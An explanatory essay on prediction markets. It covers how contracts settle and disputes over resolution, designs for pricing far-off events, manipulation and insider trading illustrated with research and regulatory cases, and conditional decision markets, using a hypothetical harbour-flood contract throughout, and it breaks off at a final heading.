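In 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and Reuters called a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes on the question. In the first two, about 93% and 94% of the voting power went to "no suit yet". In the third, held after the deadline, 93% went to NO and 5% to YES. The market settled as NO on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. Toward the end, YES never rose above 20 cents.

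So the price was a good forecast of how UMA would vote, regardless of what Zelensky was wearing. Every event contract has this problem to some degree. If the true chance of a flood is 30% and the judges will rule wrongly one time in twenty, whether or not the flood happens, YES is worth 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 32 cents. If they will rule wrongly one time in five, it is worth 38 cents. Unreliable judges push prices towards 50 cents, just as locked-up money often does.

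The minerals case is harder to defend than the one about the suit, which was at least a matter of opinion. The question was whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's mineral deal before April 2025. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the $7 million market settled as YES although the two sides had reached no agreement. A large holder of UMA tokens had cast a substantial number of votes for YES. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went "against the expectations of our users" but gave no refunds. The two governments signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, after the market's deadline.

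Voting power still seems to be concentrated. According to Dina, nine token holders controlled half of it during the Iran dispute in June 2026. A month later, a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's whole settlement process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). The *SoK* survey favours selecting a smaller panel of voters, perhaps by expertise, and allowing appeals to a larger panel for a higher fee. For a question about a flooded road, coastal engineers would be a sensible first panel.

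### Interim measures and chains of short markets

Even with good judges in 2056, traders would still bear the cost of waiting for a ruling. Several designs pay them sooner by settling on something other than the flood.

The simplest method is to pay on an **interim measure**. Suppose the town's engineers expect a 20% chance of a flood by 2055 if the quay sinks by less than 5 centimetres before 2031, and a 50% chance if it sinks by 5 centimetres or more. A contract could pay 20 cents or 50 cents in 2031, depending on how far a survey finds the quay has sunk. If traders think the quay has a one-in-three chance of sinking 5 centimetres or more, the price is ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 50, or 30 cents.

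Traders have good reason to be honest about the quay, because a survey will check them. But if the engineers' formula is wrong, the price will be wrong too. If the true chances are 40% and 80%, the risk of a flood is 53%. A trader who knows this can't profit from it, because the contract pays according to the formula, so the error can last until the road floods.

*Iterative Prediction Markets* suggests a **chain of short yearly markets** instead. In each one, people bet on whether the next year's market will lean towards YES or NO, until the last one settles on the event. A reader objected that if the final question is whether a die will show a six, the last price before the roll should be about 17%, which leans towards NO. Every earlier market would then trade near zero, and nobody would learn that the chance was one in six.

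The reader also considered a better rule, under which each contract pays the next market's price. If *p*ₜ is this year's price, and traders lose nothing by waiting a year, then

*p*ₜ = this year's expectation of *p*ₜ₊₁.

The last contract pays $1 or nothing, so the price a year before the payout should be the estimated chance of a flood. The price two years before should be the expected value of that estimate, and so on back to today. Honest trading is profitable if each year's traders trust the next year's traders to be honest, all the way to 2055.

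A chain doesn't remove the cost of waiting. If the exchange pays no interest, traders give up a year's return at every link, so thirty links cost them as much as one thirty-year contract. But the chain does guarantee an exit, since the geologist would receive next year's price without having to find a buyer.

Early payment also rewards her only if the evidence comes out early. Astral Codex Ten notes that ten years of temperatures can already show who was right about the next century of global warming, while most of the news about who will win the 2100 presidential election will arrive in 2099. If the ice sheets hold until 2050 and then give way, someone who predicted this in 2027 might lose money for 23 years in a row.

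When this year's contracts pay out at next year's price, a mistaken price can persist because traders expect it to. Suppose the geologist is sure that the chance of a flood is 30%, but expects next year's traders to put it at 60% because they have all read the same alarming book. She should buy YES at any price below 60 cents. If everybody reasons this way, the price stays at 60 cents even though nobody believes the chance is 60%. Holders of this year's contracts also have a reason to push next year's price in their favour.

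### Scoring forecasters against one another

**Reciprocal scoring** does without the event altogether. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that nobody will be able to answer in time, or ever. The organiser puts skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. In a simple version, a forecaster who reports *r* when the other group's median is *m* receives

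*a* − *c*(*r* − *m*)²,

where *a* and *c* are sums that the organiser chooses. The best report is whatever the forecaster expects *m* to be. This is also the forecaster's honest estimate if the other group is competent, tries to be accurate and has much the same evidence.

Karger and his co-authors tested this on questions that did have answers, and forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. That is encouraging for questions on which the evidence is public. But suppose the geologist has a private survey that puts the chance of a flood at 60%, and expects the other group, which hasn't seen it, to say 30%. She earns more by saying 30% too, so the scheme discourages her from using knowledge the town lacks, unless she publishes the survey first. And if both groups trust the same faulty model of the ice sheets, they will be rewarded for agreeing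 on a wrong forecast.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that deals with private knowledge better. Traders take turns, as in Hanson's market maker, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final report *r* then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the probability of a flood from *p* to *p*′ receives

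*b*[*r* ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))].

This is the same as each YES contract paying *r* dollars. The last *k* traders get a flat fee instead, because the rule doesn't work so close to the end.

With *b* at $1,000, the geologist again buys 405 YES contracts for $223 to move the price from 50% to 60%. If the final report is 60%, each contract pays 60 cents, and she makes $20. She expected to make the same amount by waiting for the flood, but now she could have it within a week. If later traders move the price back to 50%, she loses $20.

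The later traders' own evidence stops her from exaggerating to mislead them. If they bring enough of it, her report hardly affects the final one, and her best guess of where the market will end up is her honest belief. The proof assumes that all the traders are rational, don't mind risk, and start from the same probabilities before they see any private evidence. It also assumes that each has at least a little evidence, and that one trader's errors are unrelated to another's.

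The market may need many traders after the geologist. If each trader has one clue that points the right way 70% of the time, the formula from Srinivasan and colleagues requires 45 further traders to guarantee that her honest belief is within one percentage point of what she expects the final report to be, whatever she reports. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the town has only three experts. It could hire trusted forecasters to go last, but it would have to find and pay dozens of people who each know something different about the harbour.

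The design does discourage lazy agreement. If everybody repeats the opening price, they earn nothing beyond the flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues regard this outcome as possible but implausible, since honest traders would earn more. A mistake shared by all the traders is more worrying. If they all learned their oceanography from the same flawed textbook, the final report will contain the same flaw, and the market will reward traders for moving the price towards it. The few experiments on paying forecasters without using outcomes have had mixed results, and this design has been supported by proofs but was not tested in a trial when it was published.

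### Prices without a settlement date

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps real outcomes and examines what trading can achieve when nobody knows how long they will take. Traders in its market buy and sell contracts on mathematical statements. A slow but reliable process keeps proving theorems, and a contract is worth $1 once the process has proved its statement and nothing once it has disproved it. The process may never prove or disprove some statements.

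"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit them, meaning make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. From this one condition, the paper proves that the price of every statement eventually settles. The price settles at $1 if the statement can be proved, at zero if it can be disproved, and somewhere in between if it can be neither proved nor disproved.

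A stronger result applies when a simple program can generate an endless series of provable statements, each with a proof that takes far longer than the last. Eventually, the market prices each new statement close to $1 well before its proof arrives. If prices kept dipping below 95 cents forever, a trader could buy one of the cheap contracts, wait for the proof, take a profit of at least 5 cents and buy another. The algorithm rules out such unlimited profits.

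The trader in this argument can wait indefinitely, because in the model money has no other use and traders never die, so the proof gives no deadline for the errors to stop. It rules out infinitely many 5-cent errors but allows a million, each of which could last a thousand years. Slow settlement also weakens the theorem's calibration guarantee. If each answer arrives before the next bet, the average error shrinks to zero. If answers can be delayed indefinitely, the proof shows only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and it may move away from zero in between. Since the town will list only a finite number of flood contracts, even a market with a similar guarantee could misprice all of them.

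## Guarding against manipulators and insiders

Suppose the town displays the price of the flood contract outside the council chamber. A developer owns fields behind the harbour road that would be worth $100,000 more with a sea wall. He buys YES until the price rises from 30 cents to 50, hoping to frighten the council into building one. This is **pushing the price** to mislead the people who read it. A technician who maintains the water-level sensor could buy YES and then set the sensor to read high, which is **moving the settlement figure**. A gatekeeper could buy YES and leave the floodgate open in a storm, which is **causing the event**. An engineer who has read an unpublished survey of the quay could trade on it, which is **insider trading**.

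The developer makes the price a less accurate forecast, at least for a while. If traders suspect the technician, the price may predict the payout correctly but still be a poor forecast of what the sea will do. The engineer's trades make the price more accurate, so objections to them must rest on something other than accuracy.

### The case for welcoming manipulators

If the town runs Hanson's automated market maker with *b* at $1,000, the developer must buy 847 YES contracts, for $336, to raise the price from 30 cents to 50. If the chance of a flood is really 30%, the contracts are worth $254, so he expects to lose $82. Anyone who then buys NO until the price returns to 30 cents expects to gain the same $82.

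Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that such losses can improve a market. They adapted a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a market maker sees only the total of everybody's orders and sets the price accordingly. Suppose everyone expects the developer to buy about 800 contracts. When 800 extra purchases arrive, the market maker ignores them, so the push that people expect has no effect. But the developer might buy 400 or 1,200, and the market maker can't tell this variation apart from the orders of people who know something. Informed traders can therefore buy more before the price moves against them. In Kyle's basic model, an informed trader's expected profit is

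½ × *σ*ᵥ × *σ*ᵤ,

where *σ*ᵥ is the typical effect of the trader's information on the value of a contract, and *σ*ᵤ is the typical size of other people's unpredictable orders. (Both are standard deviations.) If the geologist's survey typically changes the value by 10 cents and the unpredictable orders come to 400 contracts, she expects to make $20. If they come to 100,000 contracts, she expects to make $5,000, enough to pay for a ground survey.

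In the basic model, the extra orders alone don't change the accuracy of the price, because the informed trader trades more. Accuracy improves only if the larger profits lead people to gather more information. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* concludes that rich lobbies would be good for markets on climate change, as long as almost anyone can trade.

The argument depends on traders suspecting a manipulator. If nobody has thought of the developer, traders will take his purchases as news about the quay. Informed people also need enough money to trade against him, and it costs $511 to bring the price back from 50 cents to 30. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the beliefs of the best-funded traders influence prices most, and those traders may not be the best informed. Finally, the result concerns average accuracy, but the council will read one price before one vote, and that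 price could be badly wrong.

### Older tests

Much of the early evidence suggested that attempts to push prices don't have lasting effects. The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look more likely to win. They also placed 15 bets in two related Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices soon recovered from the pushes they studied. In a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

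*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains why historical cases are hard to judge. During the campaign for Berlin's 1999 state election, for example, a party urged its supporters to push up its price in a prediction market, and nobody knows what the price would have been without their trades. An experiment with random bets avoids this problem, but 15 bets are too few to detect a small, lasting effect.

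Laboratory results were mixed. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, some traders earned more if the typical price was higher. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were no less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who made forecasts from the prices. Traders with a stake in those forecasts tried to distort the prices, but the forecasts didn't get worse. However, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, describes a 2013 experiment in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative. Inexperienced forecasters who relied on those prices tended to be wrong.

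These experiments don't fully test Hanson and Oprea's argument. The experimenters handed out all the information, so traders couldn't respond to manipulators by learning more.

### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users traded with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group, pushed it down by five in another, and left the third alone. They chose only markets in which a push would cost no more than $2 worth of play money.

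The first two groups started 10 points apart. The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had reversed less than half of the push in two months. If the flood contract behaved the same way, a push from 30 cents to 35 would leave the price at about 33 cents two months later.

Some markets recovered faster than others. This table shows how much of the push traders had reversed after a week:

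| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may have recovered faster for other reasons.

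Their model suggests that pushes to the price last because traders disagree and have limited money. Even if each trader sticks to their own opinion, they don't fully reverse a push. In a simulated market with 11 such traders, the price went only about 40% of the way back. If traders also treat the price as evidence and move their beliefs towards it, even less of the push disappears. An outside forecast helps because traders then have less need to learn from the price.

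Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by four points at an average cost of about $16. The effect on prices shrank, apparently faster than before, but was still there six days later. They suspect that a push of the same size would last longer in a very large market, where reversing it costs more, but nobody has tested this.

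The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because it measured how long pushes lasted, not how accurate the prices were. The traders also had no particular reason to expect a manipulator. But the developer won't announce himself either, and his best choice may be a modest push that looks like an ordinary opinion. He could also repeat the push, which Rasooly and Rozzi didn't try.

### When readers stop trusting the price

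A price is useful only if the people making the decision are willing to use it. Choo and colleagues tested this at the University of Exeter in 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers. As in Plott and Sunder's experiments, one of three states was true. Half of the traders knew that one of the wrong states was false, and the other half knew that the other was false. The traders traded a complete set of contracts for two minutes. The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy.

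A policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, and a wrong one lost each manager 400. Keeping the status quo earned 100. A manager therefore needed to be at least 62.5% sure that a policy was right before voting for it, since 0.625 × 400 − 0.375 × 400 = 100. In about half the rounds, two traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose one particular wrong policy.

When everyone knew there were no manipulators, the highest price identified the true state in 93% of markets, and 89% of the managers' votes followed it. In other sessions, managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. In the rounds that had none, the highest price was right 95% of the time, but only 76% of votes followed it. A manager who always followed the highest price would have earned 374 units on average. Managers actually earned 237, or 37% less.

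That comparison relies on hindsight, because the managers couldn't be sure which rounds had manipulators. But across all the rounds in those sessions, always following the highest price would still have earned 242 units, much more than the managers' own votes earned.

Manipulators did real damage. The highest price was right in 75% of markets when everyone knew about them and in 68% when people could only suspect them. Even then, following the price would have been better than keeping the status quo, but the managers' actual votes did worse. Some managers voted against the price, which was usually a mistake.

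The students had known the market for about an hour, whereas a council might learn to trust a price with a good record. But the harbour road contract won't have a record before the vote on the wall. An opponent of the wall might be able to make the council ignore a good price without trading, just by spreading a rumour that the developer has been buying.

### Moving the settlement figure

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether bitcoin would end a five-minute window at or above its starting price. The contract settled on Chainlink's reading of the bitcoin price, which closely follows the price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Someone who had bet on a rise could therefore buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push its price to the starting price or higher.

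In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found signs that traders did this. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was close to even as in the rest. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the trades weren't a response to lasting news.

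Dai and colleagues then selected, without looking at the outcomes, the 10% of windows with the most one-sided late trading for their level of activity, about 1,600 windows. A side priced at 90 cents or more just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time in the selected windows when the late trading ran against it. Hedging is unlikely to explain this trading, because a contract that is almost certain to pay leaves hardly any risk to hedge.

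Dai and colleagues also used Polymarket's public records to identify who gained. They classified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators because of their profits in the selected windows. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in those windows and broke even in the others. Small traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million. These sums are less certain than the price pattern, because accounts chosen for their profits are bound to look successful.

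On 7 August Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. After the change, late pushes overturned likely outcomes no more often than usual. The researchers applied their rule to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 accounts with profits of $7.4 million. Over an equally long period after the change, the same accounts made $8,000. Their profits would probably have fallen anyway, because the accounts were chosen for past profits, but that effect is not usually as large as the 99.9% drop seen here.

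Longer contracts also helped. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contracts, late trading rose by only 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. A longer window gives bitcoin more time to move away from the contract's threshold, so a last-second push is less likely to change the outcome.

The flood contract's length doesn't give it this protection, because it pays YES if the water reaches the threshold at any time up to the end of 2055. The technician therefore has thirty years in which to produce one false reading. Requiring 30 minutes of continuous flooding works somewhat like an average, since pouring a bucket of water over the sensor wouldn't be enough, but it doesn't stop someone from changing the sensor's settings for an hour.

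### Trading on secret knowledge

Suppose the engineer's unpublished survey raises the estimated chance of a flood from 30% to 60%. If she buys YES, the price moves towards 60 cents, and the council gets a warning before the survey appears. If the rules bar her from trading, the price may stay at 30 cents. The case for letting insiders trade is that they know the most and have the most reason to correct a wrong price.

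American commodities and derivatives law partly supports this view. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that regulators have traditionally let people trade on private information that they obtained lawfully. For example, a farmer who sees her own crop failing can buy wheat futures before the news gets out. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main federal rule against fraud in these markets, Rule 180.1, doesn't generally require traders to disclose what they know. Trading on confidential information is generally illegal when someone obtains or uses it deceptively and breaks a duty to its source. The engineer would probably break such a duty if the survey belonged to the council, but a geologist who paid for her own survey would not.

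The usual economic objection is that insiders drive others away. Suppose the town lists a contract on whether the survey will show serious sinking, and outsiders put the chance at 30%. If one trader in ten already knows the answer and the rest buy or sell at random, an insurer who posts offers has to buy at 26 cents and sell at 34 cents to break even. If half the traders know, the insurer has to buy at about 12 cents and sell at 56 cents, and few people without inside knowledge would trade at those prices.

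The effect has been weaker on Kalshi. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million trades and found that they moved prices more in markets on a single person or company, where insiders are more likely, than in markets on broader events. Yet spreads were only modestly wider, and market makers earned twice as much per contract. This was because traders bought too much YES in markets that mostly settled as NO, and their losses covered what market makers lost to informed traders. The harbour road market has few bettors who make this mistake, so insiders could do more harm there.

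Insiders can also give away secrets by betting on them. A sudden price rise before a secret raid, for example, could warn its target. Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier, took part in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Federal prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. He allegedly won $400,000. His trial was due to begin on 7 December (Cohen, 2026, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*).

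Some inside information improves a price without helping anyone make a decision. A White House teleprompter operator, Gabriel Perez, traded Kalshi contracts on which words Donald Trump would use in speeches. Fox Business' *Trump teleprompter operator ordered to pay nearly $173K over Kalshi bets* reports that he had to surrender $107,539 in profits, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years. His trades may have made the prices more accurate shortly before Trump spoke, but that can have done little good. The engineer's survey could help with a decision, because the council still has time to build a wall. But publishing the survey would inform the council better than her trades would, since a price can't show which part of the quay is sinking.

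### Causing the event

Someone who can influence the outcome can profit without inside information. George Santos, a former congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes what the CFTC, the federal regulator, found. Santos bought YES and then asked online which suit to wear to the address. The price rose, and he sold. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying NO. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport, and he sold again at a profit.

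In July, George Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay the same amount as a penalty and accept a three-year trading ban. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. It was the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. The law firm Akin suggests that insider-trading law didn't apply because the information was about Santos's own plans, so he couldn't have stolen it. An assistant who secretly traded on those plans might have broken that law.

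Kalshi's rule is much stricter than the law. It bars anyone with influence on an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Under this rule, Kalshi has fined two election candidates who traded on their own races and suspended each for five years.

The gatekeeper's temptation to cause a flood depends on how much they could win. If the town's market maker opens at 30 cents with *b* at $1,000, a person who buys YES and then causes a flood can win at most $1,204 from it, because that is the most the town can lose on YES. Raising *b* to the $248,000 needed to pay for a ground survey increases the saboteur's possible winnings to about $299,000, so the money that encourages research can also encourage sabotage.

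The incentive can also work in the other direction, since a trader who holds NO on whether the road will flood gains by keeping the gate in good repair. However, causing a flood is much easier than preventing one, because opening the gate takes a minute and keeping the road dry takes thirty years of work.

### Defences and what they cost

The town could use several defences at once. The figures below assume the market maker with *b* at $1,000:

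| Defence | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of $100 per trader | One person can push the price from 30 cents to only 37 | The geologist alone can bring a 50-cent price back only to 45 |
| Ten times the subsidy | Pushing from 30 cents to 50 costs $3,365 instead of $336 | The town risks ten times as much, and a saboteur can win ten times as much |
| Using the average price over three months | A brief push hardly matters | Real news takes longer to show, and a lasting push still works |
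| A separate published poll of engineers | Traders are less likely to mistake a push for news | The town pays the engineers, and traders may just copy the poll |
| Two water gauges that must agree | Tampering with one isn't enough | A real flood may miss the second gauge |
| A ban on people with influence | The gatekeeper and the technician can't openly profit | The town loses some of its best-informed traders |

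Trading limits work only if the exchange checks identities, because otherwise the developer can open ten accounts. Even with checks, he could ask nine relatives to trade for him.

A ban as broad as Kalshi's would be a particular problem in a small town because it would exclude the councillors, the engineers who design the wall and perhaps every resident who can vote on paying for it. A narrower ban could cover only people who handle the gate or the sensor and anyone who has seen an unpublished survey. The town could then publish each survey quickly and let its readers trade. Somebody would still have to enforce the ban until 2055.

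The long wait for settlement makes price manipulation especially difficult to prevent. Someone who brings the price back from 50 cents to 30 may have to tie up $511 until settlement for an expected gain of $82, far less than bonds would earn. The developer ties up money too, but his reward comes from the council's vote, perhaps next spring. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets due to settle after 2025 and said that very long ones may be relatively easy to manipulate, so their results could understate the danger. A thin market on the harbour road would also lack the recent trading and outside forecasts that seemed to help markets on Manifold resist manipulation.

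The council could reduce the developer's incentive to manipulate the price by giving it less weight in its decision, but the town would then benefit less from an accurate price. If the council instead bases its decision entirely on prices, the developer could get the wall just by manipulating them successfully.

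## Choosing between options by conditional prices

The flood contract's 30-cent price combines the cases with and without a wall, so a council that wanted to use prices to decide whether to build one would need a separate price for each case.

### Bets that come with a refund

In a conditional market, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money unless a stated condition is met. Suppose someone pays 5 cents for a contract on whether the harbour road will flood by 2055, on condition that the council builds the wall. If the council doesn't build it, the buyer gets the 5 cents back. If it does, the buyer receives $1 if the road floods and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer therefore has to consider how well the wall would work, but not how the council will vote. A second market covers the case where the council doesn't build the wall. If the price is 5 cents with the wall and 55 cents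 without it, the wall seems to cut the chance of a flood by 50 percentage points.

An exchange can also assemble such a bet from ordinary contracts. Hanson shows this in *Conditional Markets* with a question about troop movements and war. Suppose one contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the council builds the wall, and another costs 2.5 cents and pays $1 if the council builds it and the road floods. These prices imply a 2.5/50, or 5%, chance of a flood if the council builds the wall. Someone who swaps a twentieth of the first contract for one of the second has made the same bet as before, because both contracts are worthless if the council doesn't build.

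Without conditional markets, people have to infer a decision's effect from ordinary prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) does this for Graham Platner, a candidate in Maine's Democratic Senate primary. After a scandal, the chance that Platner would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by the 87-point jump suggests that replacing Platner raised the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only by making Platner more likely to leave.

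Refunded bets could have given an estimate before the scandal, but the estimate might have been wrong. Traders would have expected Platner to leave mainly if something damaging came out, so the price conditional on his leaving would have reflected that damage.

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices guide the choice. Hanson proposed the idea in 1999 and soon named the version for governments futarchy, which he describes in *Futarchy* as voting on values but betting on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and check it afterwards. A proposal would become law if conditional prices clearly showed that adopting it would raise the measure.

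Hanson's reason is that governments often adopt policies that informed people already know to be harmful. He doubts that putting those people in charge would help for long, because they would start to serve themselves and others would soon know more. A betting market is open to whoever knows most at the time, and people who overrate their knowledge lose money until they stop. In the town, voters would decide how much a dry road matters compared with lower taxes, and traders would estimate whether the wall would serve those priorities.

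### Equal prices for a useful wall

Suppose the town measures its total loss from the sea up to 2055, in millions of dollars, including what it spends on a wall. A contract pays one cent for each million lost, and severe and mild seas are equally likely:

| Seas | Loss with a wall | Loss without a wall | Chance that the council builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 100 | 80% |
| Mild | 20 | 40 | 20% |

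On average, the town loses 40 with a wall and 70 without one, so the wall saves 30. The wall is worth building even if the seas turn out mild. But the council's engineers are finishing a confidential survey, and the council will build only if the survey is alarming. Traders won't see the survey before the vote, though they know how the council will use it.

Bets in the with-wall market stand only if the council builds. That happens in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so if there is a wall, the chance of severe seas is 80%. The expected loss is

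0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52.

If there is no wall, the chance of severe seas is only 20%, and the expected loss is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

Both contracts trade at 52 cents, so the wall looks useless. Each price is the correct average for the cases in which its bets stand, so the traders haven't made a mistake. But the with-wall price mostly reflects severe seas, and the without-wall price mostly mild ones. If the survey were a little more reliable, so that the council built in 85% of severe cases and 15% of mild ones, the prices would be 54 and 49, and the wall would look harmful.

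Hanson calls this error decision selection bias. His Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. The traders' information favours dismissal, but the board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way and will decide accordingly. The conditional price is then higher for keeping the chief executive. Hanson designed this as a worst case. When he drew many other relationships between the two share values, few produced the wrong advice, and he concluded that the problem is rare. But his drawings don't show how often real decisions resemble the bad cases. Towns tend to build sea walls where they expect the worst floods, so the bias would not be surprising in those decisions.

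*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), an essay on LessWrong, shows that the bias can appear even when nobody has secret information. In its example, the risk of a nuclear attack is two in seven whichever of two presidential candidates wins. But the possible fall of a foreign dictator affects both the election and the risk, so the conditional prices put the risk at one in three under one candidate and one in four under the other. The essay's proposed solution is an absolute promise, made in advance, to let the prices alone decide.

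### A 59% coin priced above a 60% coin

A market run in 2025 showed that such a promise isn't enough to make the prices right. Bolton Bailey based the market on a choice between two coins that the blogger Dynomight had described, and Hanson quotes its rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which way coin B lands. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

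Before the news, everyone knew that A was slightly more likely to land heads, but traders pushed B's price far above A's because of the refund. If B always lands heads, its price will rise towards $1, the organiser will flip it, and anyone holding a contract on B will win. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and anyone holding B will get their money back. As long as prices after the news lead the organiser to flip the right coin, anyone who buys B for less than $1 can't lose money.

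The market might pick the wrong coin, however. Call the chance of this α. Someone who buys B at price *p* gains 1 − *p* with probability 0.59(1 − α), loses *p* with probability 0.41α, and otherwise gets a refund. The buyer breaks even when

0.59(1 − α)(1 − *p*) = 0.41α*p*,

which gives

*p* = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

If α is one half, the choice doesn't depend on the news, and B's price is 59 cents. If traders expect the market to pick the wrong coin 14% of the time, B is still worth about 90 cents.

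Choosing B before the news would have been worse by only one percentage point here, but the error can be much larger. If α is zero, the break-even price is $1 even for a trick coin with a 10% chance of heads, so that coin would beat almost any other option.

The prices were a good guide by the close, because everyone knew what B was. Choosing then gives an 84% chance of heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60). Dynomight therefore proposed different rules, under which the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. If the number is 1, the market settles immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what coin B is, and otherwise nothing happens.

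Settlement and news are now equally likely to come first. If the news comes first, a buyer of B wins or gets a refund, as before. If settlement comes first and B has the higher price, the organiser flips B with a 59% chance of heads. Ignoring mistakes after the news, the buyer breaks even when

0.59(1 − *p*) + (0.59 − *p*) = 0,

or at about 74 cents. B does then trade above A, which is worth 60 cents, and if settlement comes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. In this version the bias lasts until the decision, even though the market alone makes it.

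### Putting the news before the price

Hanson accepts that both markets give badly biased prices and that following them naively would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, then news arrives, and then the decision depends on that news. He proposes avoiding this order, which he thinks is feasible in practice.

Decision-makers should either publish what they know or let anyone who shares that knowledge trade. They should also announce the decision time just beforehand, so that traders don't have to worry about a later choice based on newer information. Overcoming Bias adds that they should measure prices over a short, known period and offer extra rewards for information just before it, so that any remaining news comes out in time.

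If nobody knows when the decision will be needed, Hanson would treat each possible date as a separate decision and offer waiting as an option. In the coin example, traders would compare A, B and waiting. B would trade at 59 cents, because anyone choosing it today would not have the news. If the news is sure to arrive before the final choice, waiting would trade at 84 cents.

For the town, the obvious step is to publish the survey before trading ends. These are the prices that traders should then give:

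| Survey | Expected loss with a wall | Expected loss without a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 52 | 88 |
| Reassuring | 28 | 52 |

The wall now looks worthwhile after either survey, as it should. The two original prices of 52 came from different rows of this table. A reader of *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar point about its election example. If everybody knows before the vote whether the dictator has fallen, the risk is the same under both candidates.

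A council can easily publish a survey, but its choice may also reveal something about the council itself. A council that builds a wall may also be more likely to keep the drains clear. The price conditional on building the wall would then include some of the benefit of clear drains, making the wall seem more effective than it is. Councillors could reveal this by trading, but a ban on traders with influence, like Kalshi's, would exclude them. A town would therefore have to choose between avoiding decision selection bias and keeping insiders out.

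Waiting also has drawbacks. A wall that takes ten years to build can't be put off for long, and traders who price the option to wait must predict how well later councils will choose.

### The bronze bull

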